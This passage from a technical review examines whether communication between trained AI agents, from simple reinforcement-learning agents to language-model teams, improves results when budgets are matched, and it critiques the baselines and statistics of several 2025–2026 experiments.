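Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively use the messages, and that communication helps more when each agent sees less. Their intervention avoids the worst problem with zeroing, because 0 is one of the two symbols the agents normally send. A real difference in success would have to come from the change in messages.

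The paper doesn't report the number of test episodes or training runs, so it is unclear whether the difference is real. With separate episodes for each condition, a gap of 0.8 points would equal two standard errors at about 12,000 episodes per condition, and a gap of 1.63 points at about 6,400. Showing that the second gap is larger than the first would take about 36,000. These figures account only for test noise in one trained pair. The results therefore don't establish that the messages caused the gain, let alone a trend.

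The paper also reports that one agent moved up in 13.5% of steps after receiving a 0 and in 4.5% after receiving a 1. Both agents could see the whole grid in this test, so the goal positions may have determined both the symbol and the move. If the gap in success is real, it shows that the trained agents rely only slightly on their messages. Two more quick tests would be to set every message to 1 and to swap messages between episodes.

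Hill and colleagues also trained agents without a channel, on larger grids where each agent sees only two cells away. On a 10-by-10 grid, these silent agents never succeeded, while agents with the one-bit channel succeeded in 30.8% of episodes. A simple silent strategy should solve the task, although Hill and colleagues take this result as evidence that it requires communication. Each agent could follow a fixed route around the grid and stop at the first goal that has no teammate on it, and the 200 steps allowed are ample for this. Even two agents moving at random would succeed in about 3% of episodes. The silent agents failed to learn the task, so the comparison shows that agents with the channel learned better in this experiment, but it doesn't show that messages were necessary.

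A third type of agent sent a summary of its planned moves and succeeded in 99.9% of episodes on the same grid. These agents also had a planning module, and training it changed layers they used to choose actions. Comparing them with a team that had the module but sent no messages would show how much of the improvement came from communication.

### Coordinating without being understood

Messages can cause success even when the agents disagree about what the messages mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and a receiver, who never sees the light, opens or closes a switch. Both earn 1 if the action suits the light and −1 otherwise. The sender never sees the action, and neither agent is told which action suits which light. The agents take turns in the two roles.

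In 1,000 repetitions, pairs of agents reached a perfect average reward after 10,000 episodes. The researchers then checked how often the receiver did what the sender would have done if it had received the same signal. Their actions matched in only 49% of episodes. They matched almost always in about 40% of repetitions and almost never in another 40%.

Suppose red requires an open switch and green a closed one. Ana says "X" for red, and Ben opens the switch when he hears "X". When they swap roles, Ben says "X" for green, and Ana closes the switch. Every episode succeeds, although "X" means something different depending on who says it. Each agent learns to send signals separately from learning to respond to them, and the mismatch never lowers the reward.

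Adding a third agent reveals that the first two use the same message differently, since "X" from Ana calls for one action and "X" from Ben calls for the other. After another 10,000 episodes with the third agent, the average reward was still only 0.80, equivalent to 90% accuracy. Groups of three whose members had all interacted from the start almost always developed shared meanings, and their reward returned to 0.99 after a fourth agent joined. Groups of three in which two members had never interacted still had this problem.

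The signals did help the mismatched pairs. Without them, a receiver could be right only half the time, and swapping signals between episodes would return the pair to that level. This doesn't show whether the agents share a language. Testing that requires checking how each agent interprets the other's signals or pairing the agents with new partners.

### What would justify saying that messages helped?

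To show that the messages caused the gain, researchers need two comparisons, each repeated over several training runs. Communicating teams should score higher than silent teams trained on the same compute budget, and their scores should fall when they receive messages from other episodes instead of the current one.

| Better than retrained silent teams? | Worse with swapped messages? | Most likely explanation |
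|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The learned messages helped |
| Yes | No | The gain came from extra weights, extra losses or a weak silent baseline |
| No | Yes | The team relies on messages but could have done as well without them |
| No | No | The agents did not learn to use the channel, or the task offers nothing to communicate |

In the first case, something else could still explain part of the gain, so the silent teams should have the same extra losses, and teams trained with scrambled messages should do clearly worse than communicating ones. It also helps to predict how a specific change will affect the receiver. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed a fact held by the sender in one of their artificial tasks, the receiver switched to the answer that the new fact implied in 72.9% of cases. A general disturbance to the network would not favor that answer.

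In the earlier example, communicating teams reached 80%, silent teams 70%, and teams with scrambled messages 71%. Suppose the communicating teams fall to 62% when their messages are swapped. The experimenter can then say that the learned messages helped and that the channel added about 10 points. The 18-point fall shows only how much the trained teams depend on correct messages. If they instead scored 79% after the swap, the messages could explain little of the gain, and the experimenter would have to look for its cause in how the teams were trained.

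## What have budget-matched experiments with trained language-model agents found?

Among the 2026 experiments that train teams of language models, s³ comes closest to measuring Δ(B). Jha and colleagues trained teams with and without messages, gave every agent the same token allowance, and tested the teams on held-out problems. In the maze task, communicating teams of four beat independent agents by 9.4 percentage points and silent teams by 19.3. Most of the 19.3-point gap existed before reinforcement learning began, and much of it reflects a disadvantage that the silent teams acquired from their demonstrations.

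### How s³ trains a team

Each team consists of four copies of a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters for mazes and 0.6 billion for number sorting. When a message arrives, the recipient sees who sent it but not what it contains, and chooses whether to read it. Messages bring no reward or penalty of their own, but writing them uses part of the sender's allowance.

Training consists of 200 updates. In each maze update, eight communicating teams attempt each of 16 mazes. The algorithm compares a team's reward R with the rewards of all eight teams in the same maze:

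advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The algorithm then raises the probability of everything an above-average team wrote, including reasoning, moves and messages. If six of the eight teams succeed, and we ignore the token cost, the advantage is 0.58 for each successful team and −1.73 for each of the others. The algorithm doesn't assign credit to individual agents or messages.

Agents trained alone make 32 attempts at each maze, while teams of four make eight, so both conditions collect 512 agent trajectories per update. Each agent can generate up to 8,192 tokens. The silent teams train exactly like the communicating ones, including the shared reward, but without the messaging tools. The final test uses 32 held-out mazes and six evaluation seeds, for 192 episodes per condition.

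### Number sorting has no silent baseline

Jha and colleagues compared three ways of training communicating teams on this task, all starting from a model that succeeded in 1.6% of test episodes. They didn't train a silent team because it would almost never produce the right list of numbers.

| Training method | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a shared reward | 93% |
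| Imitation of the model's own successful teams | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning with individual rewards | 13% |

Each condition collected attempts by 256 teams per update, but the imitation method trained agents only on the successful ones. Early in training, fewer than 3% of its teams succeeded, so each update used data from only about seven teams. The method also trained agents to copy everything those teams did, including their redundant messages.

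Individual rewards failed because agents earned more reward by staying silent. Late in training, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about six percentage points less often.

With a shared reward, most of the remaining failures had little to do with communication. In 83% of the failed teams from the second half of training, some agent had received every number but copied one wrongly, dropped or repeated one, or left the list unsorted. The exchange worked in teams larger than those used in training. With eight agents, the shared-reward teams succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for the imitation teams. At twelve agents the gap was 18 percentage points, and at sixteen every method performed poorly.

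Comparing the three methods measures how well each one teaches agents to exchange their numbers, but it does not show how much a team gains from having a communication channel.

### Two baselines for the maze

Any agent can find the maze's exit alone. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, junctions are ten moves apart, and the exit is in one of 27 rooms at the far end. The shortest route takes 30 moves, but a full search can take 780, which is usually more than an agent can make with 8,192 tokens.

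| Condition | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| Communicating teams | 89.6% |
| Best-of-four, agents trained alone | 80.2% |
| Silent teams | 70.3% |

Jha and colleagues tested these differences with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons in its group. The 9.4-point gain over best-of-four has a standard error of 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.03. The correction doubles this to 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 19.3-point gain over silent teams has a standard error of 3.6 and remains significant, with a corrected p-value of about 0.009.

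The silent teams scored ten points lower than agents that had trained alone, even though the teams' shared reward should have encouraged their members to spread out.

The cause was their habit of taking the first door listed. The agents that trained alone spread out by chance, with 36%, 32% and 32% of their first moves going to the three doors. Jha and colleagues sorted the training mazes by how many moves a single agent would need if it tried the doors in the listed order. The silent teams' success rate fell from 95% on the easiest fifth of mazes to 53% on the hardest fifth. Communicating teams did six percentage points worse than silent teams on the easiest fifth and 34 points better on the hardest.

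An average gain therefore depends on the mix of mazes in the test. The test has only 32 mazes, so the silent teams' score would be noticeably lower if a few more had exits behind the third door. The standard errors don't include this variation.

### What the agents learned from demonstrations

Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated scripted explorers in smaller mazes. Testing the models at this stage separates the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. All figures below are for four agents on the held-out mazes.

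| Condition | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating teams | 84.9% | 89.6% | +4.7 ± 1.3 |
| Best-of-four, agents trained alone | 81.8% | 80.2% | −1.6 ± 1.3 |
| Silent teams | 69.8% | 70.3% | +0.5 ± 2.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, the communicating teams already led the silent ones by 15.1 points. Training increased that lead by 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the changes in the two groups' scores are independent, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The communicating teams' lead over best-of-four grew from 3.1 to 9.4 points with training, but a quarter of that increase came from the agents trained alone getting worse.

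The table also shows how much learning from demonstrations with messages handicapped the silent teams. They started at 69.8% success, while four agents that had learned from message-free demonstrations in the same mazes succeeded 81.8% of the time. Neither group could communicate in the test, so the 12-point difference comes from what they had imitated. The scripted explorers preferred branches that no teammate had claimed, and a model that has learned to choose this way probably takes the first door when no claims arrive.

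A fairer silent team would start from the message-free demonstrations and then train with a shared reward. If that training added half a point, as it did for the actual silent teams, this team would finish at about 82%, and the gain from communication would be about 7 points. This is a guess, because a different starting point could change how much the team learns from the shared reward. But it suggests that 19.3 points is a large overestimate of Δ(B).

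The maze teams also got their messages from the script. Throughout reinforcement learning, they kept its two message templates, one for claiming a branch and one for reporting it empty, and used them about as often as they had before. The maze task therefore provides much weaker evidence that reward can teach agents to communicate than the number-sorting task, where teams received no demonstrations and only one example message in the prompt.

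Jha and colleagues also trained maze agents without demonstrations. The communicating teams rose from 2.6% to 13.5%, and best-of-four from 12.0% to 15.1%, so communication gave no advantage at this budget. The messaging tools seem to have hurt the untrained model, which often made up reports of where the exit was in its early messages. The communicating teams improved faster and might have overtaken best-of-four with more training. But their agents chose the first door in 99.9% of first moves, so they had not yet learned to divide the search.

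### How the messages helped

Agents in communicating teams repeated much less of one another's work, and the overlap between the rooms they visited was nearly half that in silent teams. But all four agents announced a branch before reading anything, and 40% of these opening claims duplicated a teammate's. After reading a teammate's claim at the same junction, an agent chose a different door only 58% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it chose among the three doors at random.

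The teams' results after false reports show that the agents acted on what they read. Agents sometimes announced that a branch was empty after seeing less than half of it. Teams in which an agent had read such a report about the branch with the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Harder mazes may produce more false reports, which would explain part of the difference. Swapping messages between episodes would give a cleaner estimate of the reports' effect.

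### The gain disappears in larger teams

Jha and colleagues tested the same trained models in groups of one to sixteen. The table compares the communicating teams with equal numbers of agents that trained alone.

| Agents | Gain from communication, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
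| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A single agent from a communicating team was worse at finding the exit than an agent trained alone. The gains with four and six agents therefore can't come from better individual searching. The gains disappear with more agents because larger groups of independent agents almost always succeed, as the best-of-N formula predicts.

The gain at six agents is smaller than at four but more precisely estimated, and it remains significant after the correction. However, the researchers corrected separately at each team size. If the correction covered all seven sizes, the six-agent gain would see its p-value rise from about 0.02 to 0.12.

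With communication, smaller teams could reach similar success rates. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six independent ones, and six did nearly as well as eight independent ones. It is less clear whether communication also saves computation. Communicating and independent teams had about the same success per generated token at four and six agents. At twelve agents, it was lower for the communicating teams, but the difference was not significant after correction.

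### What the budget left unequal

The conditions had equal token allowances but used different numbers of tokens. The published success rates and efficiencies imply that, late in training, communicating teams used about 50% of their allowance and agents training alone used about 77%, which is about one and a half times as many tokens per update. Teams used fewer because a team stops as soon as one member finds the exit, while an agent training alone has to find it without help. A larger training budget therefore can't explain the communicating teams' lead over agents trained alone.

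Each update also gave the non-communicating agents more results to learn from, with 512 separate successes or failures compared with 128 for the communicating teams, one per team. This should have made the non-communicating agents' updates less noisy, but their success in the test fell slightly over training. All the maze conditions used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally well.

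The allowance doesn't count the tokens that agents read. The communicating teams sent about 10 messages per 100 moves and made about 460 moves per maze, so they sent roughly 45 messages per maze, almost all broadcast to three teammates. At an assumed 25 tokens per message, the team would read about 3,400 tokens in addition to the 32,768 it may generate. This addition is far too small to turn a clear advantage into a loss.

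The most serious limitation is that each condition had only one training run, so the standard errors leave out the variation between runs. If separate runs differed with a standard deviation of just 3 points, the standard error of the 9.4-point gain would rise from 3.1 to 5.3. That gain would then be less than two standard errors, though the gain over silent teams would still be more than three.

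A second communicating maze team provides a partial replication. Jha and colleagues trained it starting from the same demonstrations and rewarded each agent only when that agent found the exit. The team succeeded in 90.6% of test episodes, 10.4 points more than best-of-four, and the difference remains significant after correction. Two training runs with messages have now ended close to 90%, but the experiment has only one run of solo agents for comparison, so repeating that run would be especially valuable.

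### Experiments in which every team communicates

A comparison between two kinds of messages can be mistaken for a test of whether communication helps. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiffMAS, which trains language-model agents to pass information without turning it into text. The agents work one after another, each adding to a shared internal cache, and the last agent writes the answer. Because the cache consists of continuous numbers, training can adjust how the model writes to it and reads from it, much as DIAL did with simpler networks.

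For mathematics and science, the researchers trained the system on correct solutions to 210 problems. They used the same examples and settings to train a text-based team, whose agents passed ordinary written messages. The text-based team's training covered only how a single agent solves problems. The table gives the accuracy of both teams with an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Learned internal channel | Fixed text messages |
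|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.8% | 81.2% |

The paper's headline result is that DiffMAS scored 26.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than a single model without the extra training. The text-based team made the same gain, so the improvement can't be credited to the learned channel. The differences on the other tests favour the learned channel but are imprecise. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a difference of 6.7 points is two problems. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a gap of 6.6 points is about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

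Yu and colleagues compare the two channels after equal training. Measuring Δ(B) would require a model or team with the same training and no channel. If that model or team also reached 76.7% on AIME 2024, neither channel would have helped on that benchmark. The comparison also equalises training examples rather than computation, and writing text takes a different amount of computation from extending a cache.

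In *TeamGym*, Park and colleagues compare communicating teams before and after training. In one experiment, they train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer financial questions when each participant holds one of the facts that determine the answer. The speaker either chooses who speaks next or ends the discussion and answers. The reward depends only on the final answer, which another language model scores.

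On held-out questions for teams of four, the average score rose from 25.5% before training to 40.8% after. The researchers trained the model three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −7 to 37 points. A different model, trained once, gained 18.8 points on the same questions, which makes a real improvement more likely.

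To find out where the improvement came from, Park and colleagues took discussions from before and after training and had both versions of the model write a final answer to each. On 40 validation questions, the discussions held after training raised the score by an average of 7.0 points. Using the trained model to write the answer made no detectable difference. Training had therefore improved the discussion rather than the writing of the final answer.

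But more discussion doesn't guarantee a better answer. In another of their experiments, a coordinator questions participants about legal contracts. The test used 26 problems of a type left out of training. Before training, the coordinator questioned every participant on 20 of them. After training, it did so on all 26, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

Both versions of these teams used messages. No participant could solve a problem from its own facts alone, so a silent team would do badly, and the interesting comparison is between better and worse ways of communicating.

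### Messages or more computation?

When a team does have a counterpart without interaction, the team often gets more computation. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and three more to act as critics. A critic reads the question and all three solutions, then writes its own answer. Its training signal is

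2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0 − the share of the three solutions that are right) + a small bonus or penalty for length

A critic that is right when all three solutions are wrong gets 2 from the first term. If all three are right, it gets nothing for agreeing. This should encourage critics to correct mistakes instead of repeating the majority's answer.

Averaged over five sets of problems and ten evaluation seeds, the critics were right 41.9% of the time and the first three agents 36.7%. The 5.2-point gain combines the effects of reading other solutions and making a second attempt. It required little special training. The original model gained 3.8 points from the same procedure, and a model trained elsewhere to solve problems alone gained 5.0. Replacing the special training signal with a standard one lowered the critics' accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points.

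The whole procedure generates about 34,000 tokens per question. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with voting or a strong single model on the same inference budget. The 36.7% is the average accuracy of individual agents, so a vote among their answers might score higher. The experiment shows that the trained procedure works better with its second round than without it, but not that this round is the best use of the tokens.

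*Avalon-M1* makes this kind of comparison with a much larger model, which has 120 billion parameters. A lead agent, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. The researchers compared this organisation with a single agent that had to keep working until it had generated as many tokens as the organisation had. They also ran eight independent agents and had another copy of the model choose one of their answers. These are the average scores over the 14 benchmarks on which they tested all four versions.

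| How the trained model works | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% |
| One agent with as many tokens as the organisation | 55.9% |
| Eight independent agents and a selector | 55.5% |
| Organisation with up to eight specialists | 56.3% |

On average, the organisation beat an ordinary single agent by 4.1 points, but by only 0.4 points when the single agent generated as many tokens. It beat eight independent agents by an average of 0.8 points, but the gap was larger on some tasks. It won by 11.8 points on a test of professional work, where agents can divide a job between them, and lost by 7.8 points on web research, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the selector can recognise it.

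All four versions use the same weights, and about 90% of the training tokens came from teams. A model trained only to work alone might have done better as a single agent, but the researchers didn't have enough compute to train one. The comparison therefore probably favours the organisation, which makes its small lead in accuracy less impressive. Its advantage in speed was clearer. The researchers estimate that the single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the organisation to reach similar scores, and the independent agents about 1.8 times as long.

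## Do messages help when agents get equal resources at test time?

The organisation in *Avalon-M1* barely beat a single agent that generated as many tokens, even though it had been trained mostly in teams. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with models not trained for the team task. These experiments measure how well a model uses a channel, not whether agents can learn to communicate, so they can't be used to estimate Δ(B). But they need far less computation than training runs and cover a wider range of tasks and models.

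### What a message can add

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* argues that messages can't add to what an ideal agent with the full context already knows. This theoretical argument does not apply when agents hold different private information. In the digit-sum game of Eccles and colleagues, no agent sees both digits, so an accurate message about the speaker's digit gives the listener about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information it could not get otherwise.

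The argument also fails when a single agent uses a long context badly. Let C be the full context and C′ the part of it that the model uses. C′ and the team's messages both derive from C, so neither can hold more information than C, but the inequality doesn't determine which of the two holds more. Suppose the answer depends on one sentence in a long document, and a model notices that sentence 60% of the time when it reads the whole document but 90% of the time when it reads only the quarter that contains it. Four agents that each read a different quarter and report reliably to a fifth would then find the answer 90% of the time.

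More generally, the argument does not account for the computation needed to reach an answer. A model's written reasoning derives from the question and the model's weights, so by the same inequality it adds no information about the answer. Yet models usually answer more accurately after reasoning for longer. The inequality describes agents with unlimited computation, so only an experiment can show whether communicating or non-communicating agents do better on a budget of 1,000 tokens.

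### Equal thinking tokens

The same paper describes such an experiment, in which a single agent and five kinds of team get equal allowances of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes before its final answer. Prompts and final answers don't count toward the allowance. The questions come from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each requires the model to find several facts in sequence, such as who directed a certain film and then where that director was born.

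The single agent uses all its tokens in one attempt. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, each worker gets an equal share of the tokens and passes its result to the next, and an aggregator writes the final answer. In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers. In the ensemble, workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and both sets of questions.

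| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average of the four from 500 tokens upwards. Its lead over debate shrinks to less than a point at the largest allowances, but the sequential team never matches it.

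The sequential team also did worse than the single agent when their answers were compared question by question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent answered 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, and only the sequential team answered another 72 correctly. The single agent's accuracy was therefore 4.4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.2. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

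A model can stop before using its full token allowance. With 10,000 tokens allowed on FRAMES, Qwen3 used about 1,300 working alone and 4,100 in debate, and it was slightly more accurate alone. Comparing the conditions by tokens actually used would therefore favour the single agent even more.

The paper slightly overstates its results when it concludes that a single agent is always the best or statistically tied with the best, except at 100 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8%, a single agent 42.8%, and a single agent prompted to weigh several interpretations first 43.6%. Debate's confidence interval doesn't overlap with either of the others, but it doesn't contain debate's own score either. The paper's tables have several such errors, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence.

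### When the budget setting doesn't work

At 100 tokens, the sequential team leads the single agent by more than 7 points, but faulty budget control probably explains much of this lead. The team leads by only 2 points on the two open-weight models, which kept to the limit, and by 13 points on the two Gemini models.

The number of thinking tokens requested from Gemini is a guide, not a hard limit. When 100 tokens were requested on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 tokens as a single agent and 281 as a sequential team. The team's accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 36.8% for the single agent, but the team used more than three times as many thinking tokens by the reported counts.

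That count may be unreliable too. With 10,000 tokens requested on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for the single agent, but the reasoning it displayed was only about 359 tokens long. The displayed text was almost the same length when the researchers requested 1,000 tokens. The model may do reasoning that it doesn't display, so outsiders couldn't tell how much computation each condition used. The researchers matched the requested budgets because those were all they could control. The open-weight results are more trustworthy, and in them the single agent beat the sequential team by 5 points at 1,000 tokens.

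The researchers also tested whether teams outperform a single agent when that agent uses its context badly. They replaced some tokens in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones before it answered. With 30% replaced, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. This fits the prediction, but the replacement damaged only the model's own reasoning, not the questions or the results that workers passed to one another. The experiment shows that a team can withstand damaged reasoning better than a single agent can, but it doesn't test whether dividing a long document helps.

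### Reading leaves less room for thinking

A budget of thinking tokens makes it free to read messages. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, instead give each agent a fixed window of tokens for both reading and thinking. In a debate among n agents, each one has

room to think = window − question − fixed overhead − (n − 1) × message length

Suppose an agent has a window of 1,000 tokens, of which the question takes 150, overhead takes 50 and each message from another agent takes 150. A lone agent has 800 tokens left for thinking, an agent in a group of three has 500, and an agent in a group of five has 200. If a typical solution takes 300 tokens, most agents in the group of five will run out of tokens before they reach an answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero until there is room for a solution and then rising steeply.

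Larger groups have more votes, but each extra vote adds less because the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, n votes are worth as much as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. For ρ = 0.3, five votes are worth about 2.3 independent votes, and no number of agents can be worth more than 3.3. The best group size balances this benefit against the lost room for thinking, so it depends on the window.

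Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting, using the same number of agents and the same window for both. The voting agents did not read one another's answers. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, which covered five models, four reasoning tasks and a range of windows and group sizes. Debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones. Every agent already had the full question, so it could get only other agents' opinions from their messages.

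### Pooling observations

Messages can be more useful when agents gather their own data. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, five copies of a model each try to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent can choose eight inputs per function and see the outputs. In the comparison below, all five agents have the same eight functions but aren't told this. They either work alone or have a message board. The table gives average scores over ten sets of functions for the five models whose gains from the message board had 95% intervals above zero.

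| Model | Isolated | With message board | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 0.943 | 0.314 (0.284 to 0.341) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 0.765 | 0.113 (0.060 to 0.173) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 0.783 | 0.104 (0.090 to 0.119) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 0.605 | 0.023 (0.001 to 0.050) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.012 (0.005 to 0.020) |

The eight other models showed no clear gain. Four of them never posted a message, yet their average scores differed by up to 0.021 between the two conditions. The gains for Terra and Fable are about as small as these differences, so they are weak evidence that messages helped.

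The score is not an accuracy. For each function it is

1 / (1 + mean squared error)

and the functions are scaled so that an agent that always predicts zero scores about 0.5. If Argon had predicted every function equally well, its rise from 0.629 to 0.943 would mean that the mean squared error fell from 0.59 to 0.06. The same averages could also arise if agents predicted 26% of functions perfectly in isolation and 89% with the board, and scored 0.5 on the rest.

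With the board, an agent can use 40 observations of each function instead of eight. Both groups make at most 40 lookups per function in total, so the comparison is a fair test of what the board adds when agents can't transfer their lookup allowances. It doesn't show that discussion improves the agents' reasoning, because a program that automatically copied every observation to every agent might produce the same gain. The experiment didn't include a group with automatic copying, which would test this, or an isolated agent with 40 lookups, which would show how well one agent can do with that much data.

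The researchers varied the number of lookups for five of the models, but not for Argon. The gains for Sol and Astra were largest with eight or sixteen lookups per function and had mostly disappeared at 32. This suggests that much of the gain came from the extra data, since an agent with plenty of its own data has less use for its teammates' data. However, the agents also posted less at 32 lookups, and some decided that their own observations were enough, so they may have missed a benefit that was still available.

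Sol and Astra gained little even when a group could pool 20 observations from four lookups per agent. Their agents often asked for general advice instead of specific values and did not notice that they had the same functions. In one run with eight lookups, Astra agents did not compare results until they had used seven. Argon agents on the same functions asked one another to wait, then divided up the remaining inputs. Forty planned observations can reveal more than forty that partly repeat one another, and automatically copying observations between agents would not prevent that repetition. Planning may explain Argon's larger gain, but this comparison covers only one pair of runs.

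A silent group could also do better than these scores suggest. The score averages over the five agents, but their predictions could be combined without discussion. For each function, the squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average of the five agents' squared errors. Scoring the average of the isolated agents' submitted predictors would provide a baseline similar to voting.

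### One programmer or two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams on programming tasks where the work is easy to divide but hard to recombine. Two agents each add a feature to the same open-source program, working on separate copies. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code. The researchers then merge their changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

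GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks alone and 183 as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair, and MiniMax-M2 completed 236 and 91. The pairs did worse even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take twice as many actions in total as a single agent.

These figures could easily be mistaken for evidence that messages do harm. But when the researchers removed the messaging tool, success rates did not change significantly for any model. We can split the loss in two:

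J(one agent) − J(pair with messages) = [J(one agent) − J(silent pair)] + [J(silent pair) − J(pair with messages)]

The first bracket is the loss from dividing the work between separate copies of the program, and it accounts for almost all of the total loss. The second is the effect of messages.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, and for most models this reduced conflicting edits. They often agreed on who would change which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% of them to agents that had been told their partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist.

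The models are from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But the more capable programming teams in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* also gained nothing measurable from messages.

### Copying other agents' discoveries

Agents can also learn by copying what works for one another, but if everyone copies, nobody looks for anything better. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) compared groups whose members could observe one another with groups of independent agents, using the same total number of tokens. The total counts every agent's tokens, including those used to make a discovery that others then copy. The agents learn by keeping a record of what they have tried, and their weights never change.

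In the first experiment, ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before each choice, an agent may look at another agent's last choice and its payoff. The agent decides whom to observe and which option to choose within a single budget of 4,096 tokens per round. A simple hand-written algorithm earned about 0.26 more per round when it could observe others, so the observations contained useful information.

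Language models did not reliably benefit from observing others. At equal tokens, observation changed the reward (± standard error) by 0.14 ± 0.33 for Qwen3-14B, 0.37 ± 0.34 for Ministral-3-14B and −1.24 ± 0.45 for GPT-OSS-20B. None of these differences is significant after correction for three comparisons.

In 93% of comparable cases, the option a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found itself, but the group as a whole tried far fewer options. Qwen agents sometimes thought for so long about whom to observe that they had no tokens left to choose, and they completed only 81% of their choices, compared with 98% for independent agents. Reserving half the tokens for the choice fixed this, and forcing some private exploration made GPT-OSS agents try more options, but neither change gave the observing groups a reliable advantage.

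In the second experiment, five agents wrote and revised their own instructions and could copy one another's. At equal tokens, accuracy was 0.14 ± 0.35 points higher with copying for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 ± 0.85 points higher for GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens over the whole experiment when it could copy, but a group can also save tokens by searching less. Part of the saving came from the experiment's design, which required agents to test every new revision on 100 examples but let them copy an existing one without a test.

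GLM groups that spread their four observations per agent over the whole experiment finished 2.4 ± 0.5 points above groups that made all four early, probably because the other agents needed time to produce something worth copying. Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own tasks, so agents had no incentive to explore for the benefit of others. A shared reward could provide that incentive, since it encouraged agents in s³ to share their numbers.

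### Saving time without saving computation

A budget can limit either the team's total computation or the time it takes, and communication affects the two differently. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) analyse teams in which each agent receives part of a long input. They prove that a single agent can imitate any such team by carrying out each member's steps in turn, using at most a constant factor more steps than the whole team. Messages therefore can't reduce total computation by more than a constant factor. They can reduce the time, but a team of w agents still takes at least as long as 1/w of its total steps.

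The time a team saves depends on the task. Suppose the agents must work out whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an even number of ones. One agent takes about 1,024 steps. Thirty-two agents can check 32 bits each and then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, so they finish in about 37 steps. The total computation is still roughly 1,024 steps, and the number of messages grows with the number of agents.

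| Task | Messages | Time | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one item in a list divided among w agents | Constant | Constant | Proportional to w |
| Track a state through N changes | Proportional to w | About N/w + log w | Proportional to N |
| Follow a chain of k facts divided among w agents | Proportional to k | About k | Up to w × k |

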